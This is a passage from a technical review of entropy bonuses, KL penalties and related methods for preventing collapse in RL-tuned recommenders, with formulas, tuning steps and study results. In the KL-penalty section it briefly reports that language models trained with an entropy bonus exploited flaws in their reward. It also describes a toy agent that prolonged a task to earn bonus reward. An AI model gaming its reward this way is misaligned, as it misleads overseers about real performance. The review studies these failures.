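Beam search can also miss items that the model ranks highly, because it chooses first codes by their total probability, regardless of how that probability is divided among items. Suppose one first code has a probability of 0.6 spread evenly over a hundred films, and another has 0.4, all on *Solaris*. A search that keeps only one code at each step discards *Solaris*, although it is by far the most likely film.

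*Where Beam Search Loses Top-Ranked Items* (Yao and Zhu, 2026) measured how often beam search misses the items a model ranks highest, by scoring every item in catalogues of up to 18,357 products. A beam that kept 50 partial sequences recovered between 88% and 99% of the model's true top ten, depending on the dataset and the type of ID. Every missing item had dropped out at the first code. Keeping 100 sequences at the first code and fewer later raised recovery to at least 98% with no more search effort. On the sports data, this change found the item chosen next for only 18 more of the 35,598 users.

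At that width, search errors affect at most about one item in a list of ten, so a very narrow list mainly reflects the model's own ranking. Yao and Zhu point out that a more faithful search can also reproduce the model's popularity bias more faithfully.

Results for narrower beams look much worse. *ReSID* (Zou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) kept only 20 sequences and used IDs with six codes. When the user's next choice was a tail item, the beam had lost it by the second code 62.5% of the time and by the end 90.2% of the time, compared with 58.7% for head items. Because these figures track the items users chose, they include cases where the model gave the item too low a probability for even an exact search to find it. On beauty products, for example, Yao and Zhu's 50-sequence beam lost about 87% of users' chosen items within two codes but kept 89% of the model's own top ten.

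Beam search can cause concentration. It can also hide it, because it never returns the same item twice, whereas independent draws would show the repetition. In *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that independent draws often repeated items, and that even a sampler designed to increase variety became less diverse as training went on. Their switch to beam search is reasonable for training, but it removes a visible sign that the policy has narrowed.

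### A diagnostic sequence

The four tests below distinguish between most of these causes. The random-reward test needs a new training run from the start, but the other three can begin with existing models.

1. **Compare the tuned policy with the supervised start.** If the tuned policy is no narrower, tuning is not the cause, and the place to look is the training data, the supervised loss or the item codes. It also helps to compare the supervised start with a conventional recommender. On Beauty, for example, Li and colleagues' supervised model had 1,317 distinct first-ranked items and SASRec had 3,407, although SASRec was less accurate. If the tuned policy is narrower than its start, the reward and the optimiser are both suspects.

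2. **Repeat the tuning with a random reward.** Everything else should stay the same, including the learning rate, and several runs are better than one. If exposure still narrows, the optimiser is at least partly responsible, and lowering the learning rate is the obvious first change. If it doesn't, random drift is not the problem, but the covariance effect may be.

3. **Rank the catalogue directly with the reward model.** If few items come first, the scores themselves are narrow, and a policy that learned them perfectly would be narrow too. One of Li and colleagues' other scoring models put only 603 items first on Sports, fewer than the supervised start's 840. If the direct rankings are varied but the tuned policy isn't, the next step is to tune again with centred scores. An improvement points to the item averages. If centring makes little difference, the optimiser's response to informative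 rewards becomes the main suspect, and an entropy bonus is worth trying. (This test doesn't apply to a reward taken only from the log.)

4. **Sample from the policy instead of using beam search.** Ten independent draws per user, with the usual mask and a temperature of 1, show where the probability lies. If the draws keep returning the same few items, the policy itself is concentrated, and an entropy bonus acts directly on that. If the draws are varied but the beam's lists are narrow, the variety is being lost in decoding. Scoring the whole catalogue exactly, where that is affordable, then shows whether a wider first step would recover it. If the exact top ten is just as narrow, sorting by probability is responsible, and an entropy bonus will help only if it changes the order of the items.

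More than one test can come back positive. In the single-code Sports experiment at the highest learning rate, the number of distinct first-ranked items fell from 463 to 356 with a random reward, 241 with the centred score and 133 with the raw score. The fall with a random reward shows that the optimiser was narrowing exposure, and the gap between the centred and raw scores shows that the item averages were too. Combining the lowest learning rate with the centred score left 385 distinct items, so an entropy bonus or another remedy would still have some narrowing to address.

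## Adding an entropy term and setting its strength

An entropy bonus changes which policy scores best. For a single recommendation, a simple formula gives the best policy. The formula shows when the bonus can change users' lists and why the bonus strength is hard to set in a large catalogue.

### The best policy under a bonus

For one user, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(i) r(i) + α H(π).

Let π*(i) = exp(r(i)/α) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(r(k)/α) over all items k. Then r(i) = α log π*(i) + α log Z, which turns the objective into

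J(π) = α log Z − α KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. Taricco gives the corresponding result for rewards that add up over many steps. If *Arrival* earns a reward of 1.0 from Ana and *Solaris* earns 0.9, the best policy with an α of 0.1 is 2.7 times as likely to recommend *Arrival* as *Solaris*, with probabilities of 73% and 27%. That policy scores 1.03, compared with 1.02 for an even split and 1.0 for always recommending *Arrival*.

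An item with a higher reward always gets a higher probability under this formula. α affects how much higher, but not the order. If training reached the optimum, a service that sorts by probability would show Ana the same ten films with an α of 0.01 as with an α of 10. This is easy to miss because the logged entropy would be very different.

A bonus can still matter if the service samples its recommendations. *IncVNM* (Wei and Liu, 2026) describes a recommender that samples products with uncertain payoffs, such as financial assets. It estimates each product's expected utility for the user and draws the list using the formula above. A service that samples can also get the effect of a larger α without retraining, by raising the serving temperature T. At the optimum, the probabilities are proportional to exp(r/(αT)), so doubling T has the same effect as doubling α.

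The bonus can also change what the policy tries during training, and so what it learns. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proves that the gradient of the expected reward is at most twice the policy's entropy, so a policy that is almost certain learns very little. Higher entropy gives unlikely items more chances to appear in a group and earn a reward. The benefit is probably smaller when a beam search generates the training candidates, because the search keeps the highest-ranked sequences even when others are almost as probable.

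Finally, training in practice stops before reaching the optimum. Plain policy-gradient updates can move probability from *Solaris* to *Arrival* even when the two films are equally good. With an entropy bonus, the best policy gives them equal probability, so the bonus counteracts that drift and may change the films' final order.

### Where the fixed order breaks down

The result about order assumes a single recommendation and a bonus on the entropy of whole items. Software written for language models usually computes the entropy of the next-code distribution after each sampled prefix instead. It adjusts each distribution separately, which leaves out the effect of an early code on the entropy of later distributions. Shen derives the full gradient, which includes that effect.

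The difference can put a worse item first. Suppose *Arrival* and *Solaris* share a first code and would each earn a reward of 1.0, while *Heat* has a different first code and would earn 0.95. With α at 0.1, the best policy gives *Arrival* and *Solaris* 38% each and *Heat* 23%. With a separate bonus at each code, the shared code gets 62% and *Heat*'s code 38%. *Arrival* and *Solaris* then get 31% each, and *Heat* comes first because no other film shares its first code.

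When training covers whole sessions, an entropy term can also reward the agent for prolonging the task. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, distinguish between an entropy term that affects only the current policy update and one that also counts towards long-run reward. In one of their toy tasks, an agent loses 0.05 for every step until it reaches the end of a short chain. With α at 0.2, acting at random initially earned a bonus of about 0.14 per step, which outweighed the penalty, so the agent earned more reward by never finishing. Training with that fixed α made hardly any progress. Removing entropy from the long-run reward but keeping it in the policy update solved the problem.

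If a recommender trained on sessions is rewarded for the entropy of later recommendations, it could similarly learn to favour items that prolong the session or lead to histories where its policy has high entropy. It may therefore do better without that reward, even though the reward for each code within an item needs to include the entropy of the item's other codes.

### A catalogue of 10,000 items

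Suppose that ten of the 10,000 items in a catalogue are relevant to Ana and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. Under the best policy, the relevant items' total share of the probability is

10 exp(1/α) / [10 exp(1/α) + 9,990].

The table gives this share for three catalogue sizes, with ten relevant items in each.

| Items in the catalogue | α = 0.05 | α = 0.10 | α = 0.15 | α = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
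| 100 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 96% | 44% | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 18% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

In the catalogue of 10,000 items, raising α from 0.10 to 0.20 shifts the policy from nearly always recommending relevant items to mostly recommending irrelevant ones. At 0.15, each irrelevant item has a probability of only about 1 in 18,000, but there are 9,990 of them, so together they make up more than half of the recommendations.

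With N items, of which k are relevant, the two groups have equal shares when

α = 1 / log[(N − k) / k],

which is 0.145 here. At half that strength, the irrelevant items hold only k/N of the probability, or 0.1%. The bonus therefore goes from having almost no effect on relevance to ruining it within a factor of two. The threshold also varies between users. At 0.15, a user with a hundred relevant items would get one of them 89% of the time, while a user with only one would get it 7% of the time.

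Shen derives a bound on how much an entropy bonus can reduce reward. For a single choice, the bound includes a term α log(N/k), which in this example also reaches the full reward of 1 at an α of about 0.145. In a test with 100,000 actions, a bonus improved learning when ten or fifteen of them were optimal, but not when five or fewer were. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) attributes instability in language models to the same long tail, and there a bonus can drive the policy to a uniform distribution.

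The problem is worse when rewards come from logs. If 60% of users like Ana watch *Arrival* next and 40% watch *Solaris*, the two films have expected rewards of 0.6 and 0.4. With no other films in the catalogue, an α of 0.49 would reproduce those proportions. With 9,998 other films that have zero expected reward, the same α would give *Arrival* and *Solaris* a combined probability of only 0.06%. Lowering α to 0.05 raises their combined share to 94%, but *Solaris* gets less than 2%, and no value of α gives it more than about 2.4%. In a large catalogue, a plain entropy bonus can't give a good second choice a substantial probability without also recommending many bad ones.

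### Fixed and decaying coefficients

A fixed α is the simplest version. It adds one number to the configuration, and its intended optimum is known. The main objection is that a value that works in one run often fails in another, as several teams training language models reported in 2025.

*Magistral* (2025), a report on reasoning models, most clearly shows that the effect of an entropy coefficient depends on the training data. With the same coefficient, a three-billion-parameter model's entropy fell when the data contained only mathematics and grew out of control when it also contained code. Raising the upper clipping limit instead worked better on both datasets. However, *SCOPE-RL* (2025) reports that both the entropy term and the higher clipping limit tended to make training unstable and reduce the reward as entropy rose.

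The effect of the entropy bonus also depends on the difficulty of the task. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, trained a four-billion-parameter model on school-level problems and on competition problems. A stronger bonus helped on the competition problems but hurt on the easier ones. At a coefficient of 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly on both.

A fixed value can also stop working partway through a run. In one of Shen's experiments, entropy stayed steady under a coefficient of 0.002 for about 175 steps and then fluctuated wildly. The best checkpoint averaged 45.2% on six mathematics tests, compared with 45.0% for GRPO without a bonus. *What Broke & Why* makes the stronger claim that a constant bonus has no stable setting, because a value that is right at step 50 may be too weak by step 200 or too strong by step 400.

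A fixed α does have an optimum when the reward is fixed, but GRPO changes the balance between the reward and the entropy bonus during training. It divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which multiplies them by about 4 when one candidate in sixteen is a hit and by 2 when eight are, but it doesn't rescale the bonus. If a group contains no hit, only the bonus has an effect. This would have been the case for most histories early in Chen and colleagues' runs.

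Recommender teams shouldn't copy entropy coefficients from language models. A 1,000-token answer drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a maximum entropy of about 11,500 nats. If the software averages the reward and entropy terms over tokens in the same way, a coefficient of 0.002 can add the equivalent of up to 23 units of reward in a task where a correct answer earns 1. For a semantic ID with three codes of 256 values each, the maximum entropy is 16.6 nats, and the same coefficient adds at most 0.03. A recommender can therefore probably tolerate a larger coefficient, though it is still likely to be sensitive to the value chosen.

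A decaying entropy coefficient, α, starts high and falls during training. *Generalizing soft actor-critic algorithms to discrete action spaces* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reduces it linearly to zero for agents that play Atari games. This makes sense if the entropy bonus is only meant to encourage exploration, but it doesn't suit a service that samples its recommendations and whose recommendations should stay varied, because as α approaches zero the best policy again recommends only the highest-reward item.

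### Target entropy with automatic adjustment

A team can choose the entropy it wants and let the software find α. The problem is then to maximise reward subject to H(π) ≥ H̄, where H̄ is the target. When the target is binding, the solution still has the form exp(r/α). Taricco describes the usual update, to which most software adds a floor at zero:

α ← α + η(H̄ − H).

Here H is the entropy measured on the current batch and η is a step size. The coefficient rises when entropy is below the target and falls when it is above.

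In a large catalogue, a target entropy is much easier to set than α. In the 10,000-item example, lowering the target from 6 nats to 4 raises the relevant items' share from 56% to 82%. A team setting α by hand would have to lower it from 0.140 to 0.119 to get the same change.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a version that treats the target as a lower limit on entropy. AER, a method by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, sets the target as a fraction of the starting entropy, which varies with the model, the data and the sampling temperature. It then moves α up or down by a fixed amount at each step. *EntroPIC* (2025) uses proportional-integral control, which responds to both the current gap between entropy and its target and the gap accumulated over time, so it can correct a small, persistent gap.

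Shen uses a target range for entropy instead of a single value. In one set-up, the coefficient α stayed at 0.002 until the third epoch. After that, it rose when token entropy fell below 0.15 and fell when entropy exceeded 0.24. Limits of 0.0006 and 0.009 on α prevented a brief swing in entropy from causing an extreme correction. When Shen tested a constant coefficient for comparison, accuracy was similar, but entropy and response length grew out of control. This supports automatic adjustment more for stabilising training than for raising accuracy.

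AER also measures a question's difficulty by the share of correct answers in its group, and gives harder questions a larger entropy bonus. This difficulty measure would need changing for a recommender whose rewards come from the log. A group of sixteen distinct candidates contains at most one hit, so almost every user would look difficult. Groups with no hit would get the largest bonus, with no reward signal to counteract it.

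An entropy target controls the amount of uncertainty but not where it lies, as Taricco points out. If only ten of 10,000 items are relevant, keeping entropy at 6.0 nats, where the office-products policy started, puts 44% of the probability on irrelevant items. An average over users can also hide the fact that some get nearly random recommendations and others get nearly fixed ones.

### A KL penalty towards the supervised start

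With a KL penalty of weight β towards the supervised starting policy π_ref, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(i) exp(r(i)/β). DPO is derived from this formula. If the starting policy gives the ten relevant items 20% of the probability, the best policy at a weight of 0.20 gives them 97%, whereas an entropy bonus of the same strength leaves them with 13%. Under the KL penalty, their share never drops below 20%, however large the weight.

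A KL penalty can also preserve second choices. If the supervised model gives *Arrival* 60%, *Solaris* 40% and other films almost nothing before reinforcement learning, a KL weight of 1 leaves *Arrival* with 65% and *Solaris* with 35%. Unlike the plain entropy bonus, the penalty affects the order of items even at the optimum, because the ranking depends on the supervised probabilities as well as the rewards, so it can change the lists of a service that sorts items by probability.

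Penalising the policy for moving away from its supervised starting point also preserves the faults of that starting point, including any popularity bias. Taricco adds that a policy can stay close to its reference overall and still lose variety in particular regions. The penalty's weight also has to be large enough to have an effect, and even the larger weight that Li and colleagues tried barely slowed the loss of exposure.

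Results from language models are mixed. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that training with an entropy bonus and no reference policy led models to exploit flaws in the reward. Rewarding low entropy instead prevented this in a one-billion-parameter model but not in a 2.8-billion-parameter one, so the missing reference seems to be part of the problem. The Skywork team dropped its KL penalty, which keeps a model close to the reference policy, because it limited later gains. But Skywork's rewards came from checking answers to mathematics and coding problems, and such checks are harder to exploit than a learned score. There is more reason to keep the penalty when tuning a recommender on a collaborative-filtering reward, which is learned.

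The two terms can also work together. With an entropy bonus of weight α and a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy is

π(i) ∝ π_ref(i)^(β/(α+β)) exp[r(i)/(α+β)].

Combining an entropy bonus with a KL penalty flattens the supervised policy's probabilities without discarding them. If two films are equally good but the supervised policy makes one seven times as likely as the other, a KL penalty alone keeps the ratio at 7. Weighting the penalty and the entropy bonus equally reduces it to 2.6, and using the bonus alone reduces it to 1.

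### Entropy over valid or plausible items

The entropy term needs the same mask as the entropy measurement. Otherwise, the bonus rewards the policy for putting probability on code sequences that belong to no item. On office products, with ten relevant items and a reward of 1, half the probability falls outside the relevant items at α = 0.17 with the mask and at α = 0.07 without it.

Shen's method, AEnt, leaves the least likely tokens out of the entropy calculation and renormalises the probabilities of the rest. It excludes 33% of tokens in one set-up and 25% in another, and adjusts the entropy coefficient automatically. It averaged 46.8% and 64.4% on the mathematics tests, compared with 45.2% and 62.5% for an ordinary entropy bonus. Shen recommends raising the excluded share until accuracy drops.

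A recommender would need to exclude far more than a third of its 10,000 items, because that would still leave about 6,700 and the threshold depends only on the logarithm of the number left. If the entropy covers 500 plausible items, including all ten relevant ones, the relevant share is 94% at an α of 0.15 and 75% at 0.20, compared with 44% and 13% with all 10,000 items.

Shen uses the current policy to choose the set of plausible tokens. This is risky in a recommender, because an item that tuning has wrongly pushed down drops out of the set and no longer gets the entropy bonus. Choosing the set with the frozen supervised model avoids this, although items to which that model gave too little probability still get no bonus.

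### Restraining high-covariance codes

KL-Cov and Clip-Cov, the covariance-based methods from *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, leave the objective alone and restrain the updates that reduce entropy most. For each token t in a batch, they compute

c(t) = (log π(t) − average log π)(A(t) − average A).

A high value means that the token was likely and did well, or was unlikely and did badly.

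Clip-Cov picks a few tokens at random from those with a high c(t) and removes them from the update. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the original settings as 0.02% of all tokens, chosen from those with a c(t) between 1 and 5. KL-Cov keeps every token in the update but adds a KL penalty to those with the highest c(t). *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) uses the top 0.02% with a penalty weight of 1. The penalty is measured against the frozen copy of the policy that generated the batch, so it slows change without tying the policy to its supervised starting point.

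Both methods are attractive because they don't push probability towards thousands of irrelevant items. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the original code, once entropy had levelled off under plain GRPO, it was more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics tests. The first two rows come from verl and the other two from Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, who used different tests.

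| Model | GRPO | KL-Cov | Clip-Cov | AER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 38.6% | 40.6% | 40.4% | – |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 45.8% | 52.2% | 50.3% | – |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 43.9% | 45.6% | 50.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 46.0% | 48.4% | 55.0% | 55.4% |

AER and Clip-Cov both beat GRPO in every experiment, but which of the two does better depends on the experiment. AER's lead over Clip-Cov is small, so these results don't show that an adaptive bonus is clearly better than restraining selected tokens.

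Clip-Cov can also fail. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov scored 60.8% on a mathematics test at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000. During the failure, most updates had no difference in rewards and no tokens for Clip-Cov to restrain, so nothing helped the model recover. This failure is relevant to recommenders because they often train on groups without a reward signal.

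The published settings also need adjusting for semantic IDs. A batch of 512 histories with sixteen candidates and three codes each contains 24,576 codes, and 0.02% of that is about five. With 1,000-token answers, the same share would be about 1,600 tokens. The lower limit of 1 is also a problem because, in a group with one hit, each miss has an advantage of only −0.26, so a penalised code reaches the limit only if it is about 48 times less likely than a typical one. Clip-Cov would therefore not act on much of the slow loss of probability among unlikely items.

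Like looser clipping limits, both methods can prevent premature narrowing but don't change which policy earns the most reward.

### DORL's "penalty on entropy"

A recommender method called DORL has a term with a similar name that measures something else. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*, train a policy on simulated users, whose responses come from a model fitted to logged data. Earlier methods of this kind subtract a penalty when the model's prediction is uncertain. That discourages rarely shown items and favours the categories that already dominate the logs. DORL adds a second term to the predicted reward r̂:

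r̃ = r̂ − λ₁P_U + λ₂P_E, with P_E = H(π_β) − log N.

P_U is the uncertainty of the prediction, and π_β is the logged policy, whatever system produced the historical recommendations. P_E is zero when the logs are spread evenly over all N items and negative otherwise. It penalises low entropy, as an ordinary entropy penalty does, but the entropy is calculated from the logs rather than from the policy being trained.

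To estimate the entropy term, DORL takes the last few items in a user's history, finds every place in the logs where the same items appeared in any order, and counts what came next. Suppose Ana has just watched *Alien* and *Blade Runner*. Her history gets a high score if fifty different films followed that pair in the logs, and a low score if the same sequel nearly always did. DORL adds up these estimates for histories of different lengths and rescales the result.

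A policy can receive the full value of this term while recommending a single film with certainty, so the term doesn't directly raise policy entropy. In the formula, the term is the same for every item the system could recommend next. It affects the policy only because training adds up rewards over a session, which favours items that lead to histories with varied logs. In one-step GRPO, subtracting the group average would therefore cancel it completely. In Gao, Zhang and colleagues' worked example, however, the history already includes the item being recommended, so the term differs between candidates and would not cancel.

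The weight on DORL's entropy penalty, λ₂, is also hard to transfer between datasets. Gao, Zhang and colleagues searched eleven values between 0.001 and 100 for each penalty's weight and chose a λ₂ of 0.05 for one video dataset and 5 for another, even though they had rescaled the entropy to lie between 0 and 1.

### A tuning procedure

The procedure below assumes that a team has already checked whether the reward or the decoder is responsible for the narrowing.

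1. **Try the serving temperature first.** If the service samples, raising T on the existing policy costs almost nothing and shows how much accuracy the extra variety would cost. If the service sorts, a bonus has to change the order of items to be useful, so the test is whether the lists change.

2. **Define the entropy.** The simplest sound choice is item entropy over valid items, with a gradient that includes the later codes. For a catalogue of thousands of items or more, it is safer to limit the calculation to a few hundred that the supervised start ranks highly, or to combine the bonus with a KL penalty.

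3. **Run a baseline with α at zero.** Jin and colleagues measured their model's starting entropy on 1,000 random training prompts, and a fixed sample of histories serves the same purpose here. The baseline shows how far entropy falls and whether accuracy is still improving when it does.

4. **Estimate a ceiling for α.** The threshold formula gives 0.16 for 500 plausible items and one rewarded item. With GRPO, it needs multiplying by the gap between the standardised advantages of a hit and a miss (4.1 for one hit in sixteen) and by the share of groups that contain a hit. With a share of 37%, the ceiling is about 0.25. This is only a rough guide, so short runs at a hundredth, a tenth and a third of the ceiling are a reasonable start. They should use the same mixture of data as the final run.

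5. **Switch to a target if no fixed value lasts.** The target should lie between the starting entropy and the level at which the baseline finished. On office products, where entropy fell from 6.0 to 3.1 nats, 4 and 5 would be sensible first attempts. The coefficient needs upper and lower limits and a small step size.

6. **Choose by accuracy and exposure.** *Not All Entropy Is Equal* found that higher entropy didn't reliably mean higher accuracy. One method's entropy fell almost to zero early in training, yet its seven-billion-parameter model still scored 71.0% on a mathematics test. For a service that samples, a useful control is the baseline policy with its serving temperature raised until its entropy matches that of the new policy. If the control is equally accurate and diverse, the bonus has added nothing.

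7. **Repeat the search after major changes.** A new reward, mask, group size or catalogue can move the right value of α.

A steady entropy curve doesn't guarantee healthy training. The image models of Tan and colleagues lost variety while their entropy held steady. The differences in reward between samples shrank at the same time, which is another sign to watch for. Entropy can also rise without any gain in variety. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025), a language model's reasoning settled into rigid templates between steps 80 and 200, during what the paper calls an entropy explosion. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) describes small language-model agents whose entropy surged late in training, after the reward had levelled off. In a simulated shopping task, one agent's reward then dropped abruptly.

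| Warning sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy follows the baseline's curve downwards | Bonus too weak | Raise α or use a target |
| Entropy approaches the logarithm of the number of valid items | Bonus stronger than the reward | Go back to an earlier checkpoint and lower α |
| Fewer groups contain a hit | Probability moving to irrelevant items, or too little reward signal | Lower α, limit the entropy to plausible items or generate more candidates |
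| α stays at its upper limit | Target out of reach | Lower the target |
| α and entropy swing back and forth | Adjustment step too large | Reduce the step or use a range |
| Entropy climbs after the reward levels off | Late instability | Stop and keep the checkpoint from before the climb |
| Entropy rises but sorted lists stay the same | Flattening without reordering | Sample when serving, or drop the bonus |
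| Entropy is on target but coverage or category entropy falls | Uncertainty among similar items, or the same items for everyone | Check entropy by code and overlap between users |

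## What entropy terms gain in diversity and cost in accuracy

Services add an entropy bonus to make recommendations more varied, and they expect to lose some accuracy. Measuring this trade-off requires training the same recommender with and without the bonus, then comparing accuracy, exposure and users' behaviour. Only one of the tests below made that comparison with real users. The others omit a measurement, combine the bonus with other changes, or apply it to every method they compare.

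### A live test at Google

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, added an entropy bonus to a Google recommender on a platform with billions of users. The policy chose among the 10 million most popular items of the previous 48 hours. The team trained it with REINFORCE on nearly a billion logged user histories, holding out 1% for evaluation. They set the weight on the entropy bonus, α, to 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 10, and trained each version three times.

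Their accuracy score, mAP@50, is high when the items a user went on to consume appear near the top of a list of 50. Topic diversity is the share of pairs of items in a list that come from different topics. A clustering algorithm sorted the items into 10,000 topics based on which ones people consumed in succession. Novelty is higher when the policy favours items with small audiences. Serendipity is the share of items in a list that the user responded well to and that came from a topic missing from their history.

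| Version | Accuracy (mAP@50) | Topic diversity | Novelty | Topic serendipity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.070 | 0.784 | −10.16 | 0.037 |
| α = 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.817 | −9.61 | 0.038 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.861 | −9.13 | 0.033 |
| α = 1 | 0.047 | 0.871 | −8.91 | 0.029 |
| α = 10 | 0.033 | 0.909 | −8.65 | 0.021 |
| Reward shaping, no bonus | 0.063 | 0.860 | −10.25 | 0.044 |

Without the entropy bonus, 21.6% of the item pairs in a list shared a topic. An α of 0.1 reduced that to 18.3% and lowered accuracy by 9%, while an α of 0.5 reduced it to 13.9% and lowered accuracy by 24%. Raising α from 0.5 to 1 removed another 9% of the original accuracy but reduced the share of pairs with a common topic by only one more percentage point. Novelty rose with each increase in α. If the novelty score uses a natural logarithm, the typical recommended item had an audience of about 26,000 people without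 the bonus and 15,000 with an α of 0.1. Serendipity barely changed at 0.1 and fell at higher values, because a strong bonus brings in many unfamiliar topics that the user doesn't care for.

For these offline comparisons, Chen and colleagues took the policy's most probable items instead of sampling, so the bonus must have changed the order of the items. An exact optimum would have kept the order, but real training doesn't reach it. This policy also computed each score from one user vector and one item vector, which limits the probabilities it can represent. A service that sorts by probability can therefore get more varied lists from a bonus, but the theory doesn't guarantee that the new order will be good.

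The offline figures probably overstate the loss of accuracy and serendipity, because the logs contain responses only to items that the old system showed.

### Entropy compared with reward shaping

The last row of the table comes from a different method, which Chen and colleagues call intrinsic motivation. It multiplies the reward by a constant when a user enjoys an item from a topic they haven't interacted with in the past week. This is a form of reward shaping, which means adjusting rewards to encourage a desired behaviour.

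Reward shaping produced the same topic diversity as an α of 0.5, but with an accuracy of 0.063 instead of 0.053 and a serendipity of 0.044 instead of 0.033. This is probably because an entropy bonus rewards putting probability on any item, liked or not, whereas reward shaping multiplies the reward, so a reward of zero stays at zero. If the main goal is more topics in each list, these results are a strong argument against the plain bonus. However, reward shaping didn't raise novelty, so the bonus worked better for recommending items with small audiences.

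Chen and colleagues then tested both methods on live traffic. The policy supplied hundreds of candidates, taking some by rank and sampling the rest. A separate ranking model chose what users saw from these and other systems' candidates. Bonuses of 0.1 and 0.5 again increased diversity and novelty, but neither significantly improved the platform's main measure of user enjoyment, and results at 0.5 were slightly worse than with no bonus. The ranking model may have hidden some of the effect, good or bad, by moving unusual candidates down the list.

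The paper's better-known results come from its other arms and aren't evidence for an entropy bonus. Reward shaping improved enjoyment, and over six weeks its users engaged with a growing number of topics compared with the control group. In another experiment, lasting two weeks, the policy also received a marker showing which past items had been both surprising and welcome. Users returned on more days than with reward shaping alone, and more of the casual users became regular ones. Chen and colleagues concluded that diversity and novelty don't necessarily improve the user's experience by themselves, and that serendipity may matter more.

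The study measured accuracy, exposure and user behaviour but doesn't report policy entropy. This makes its values of α hard to reuse, because their effect depends on the size of the platform's rewards.

### Small tasks in which diversity was free

Starnes, Dereventsov and Webster (2023), in *Increasing Entropy to Boost Policy Gradient Performance on Personalization Tasks*, found no such trade-off. They followed up the earlier comparison of policy-gradient and Q-learning agents, again using small simulated tasks. One agent had no regularisation, one had an entropy bonus, and four had other terms that measure the policy's distance from uniform. They tuned the weight of each term separately and recorded reward, policy entropy and how often each agent chose each action.

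In the handwritten-digit task, a correct label earned 1 and a wrong one −1/9, so random guessing earned zero on average. The unregularised agent used only seven of the ten labels, and its reward levelled off at about 0.6, close to the maximum of about 0.67 for an agent that never gives three of the labels. Every regularised agent came close to 1. On a harder set of small photographs, the unregularised agent used five of ten labels. The best regularised agents reached a reward of about 0.3, or roughly 35% correct.

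These tasks have one right answer per image, so preventing premature narrowing also raised accuracy.

In the third task, agents recommended one of 50 Spotify tracks to synthetic users with genre preferences. A like gave a reward of 1 and a dislike gave −1. The unregularised agent earned nearly the best possible reward with only three tracks, one of which it chose about 40% of the time. The agents with an entropy bonus or another regularising term recommended more tracks and earned more reward.

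The agent with the widest spread of recommendations regularly used about 40% of the tracks and gave the most frequent one only 8% of its recommendations. It used a term based on maximum mean discrepancy, which in this set-up amounts to the sum of squared differences between the policy and a uniform distribution. The entropy agent's results for this task appear only as charts.

Starnes and colleagues note that the music task has infinitely many near-optimal policies, which explains why more varied recommendations did not reduce reward. If Ana likes twenty tracks equally, recommending all twenty earns as much reward as repeating one. The catalogue also has only 50 tracks, so there is no long tail of irrelevant items for the policy to spread probability over. At Google, where the catalogue had 10 million items, even the weakest entropy bonus lowered measured accuracy.

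### Repetition and return visits

Gao and colleagues presented DORL, whose penalty uses the entropy of logged recommendations, alongside an analysis of whether people come back less often after a day of repetitive videos or music. One dataset held 322 million video views by 27,285 users over a month in 2022, and the other held more than a billion plays by 120,322 music listeners.

The researchers calculated a daily repeat rate for each user by dividing the number of views by the number of different categories viewed. A user who watches twenty videos from three categories in a day has a repeat rate of 6.7. They computed similar rates for individual items and, in the music data, for artists, then checked whether the user returned the next day. Active users tend to both repeat more and return more, so they compared people with similar numbers of daily views or plays. In nearly every group, the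 return rate fell as repetition rose.

This is a reason to care about variety, but it doesn't prove that repetition drives people away. Someone who opens an app to play one album may differ from someone who browses, regardless of what the recommender does. The data also cover only what people consumed, not everything the system showed them.

Gao and colleagues evaluated DORL in simulated sessions, where a policy earns reward until the user quits. They report that it captured users' interests while reducing the dominance of popular categories, and that this improved satisfaction over the session. How far that result generalises depends on when the simulated users quit, because a simulation in which boredom makes them leave will favour variety by construction. And since DORL's term doesn't reward the entropy of its own policy, its success can't show how much diversity an ordinary entropy bonus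 would gain or how much accuracy it would lose.

All these tests predate language-model recommenders tuned with GRPO. Later work adds evidence about training stability and new items, but less about what users see.

### RISER and the collapse of a tuned baseline

Ding, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sample-Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Recommendation*, developed RISER, a set of changes to GRPO. Their recommender is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that generates the title of the next item. They tested it on catalogues of video games, toys and books, each with between 10,583 and 11,252 items. They first used supervised training on the full training set, then reinforcement learning on 10,000 further examples. The reward was positive if the title matched the user's next item and negative otherwise.

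To train plain GRPO at all, Ding and colleagues had to restrict generation, apply strong KL penalties and add an entropy loss. Even then, policy entropy collapsed during the first 400 steps, and HR@1, the share of users whose next item ranked first, rose and fell erratically.

This result is evidence against relying on an entropy bonus alone to prevent collapse, but it doesn't show that every bonus would fail. Ding and colleagues don't report the weight of their entropy loss or compare runs with and without it, so a stronger bonus, or one with an automatic target, might have prevented the collapse.

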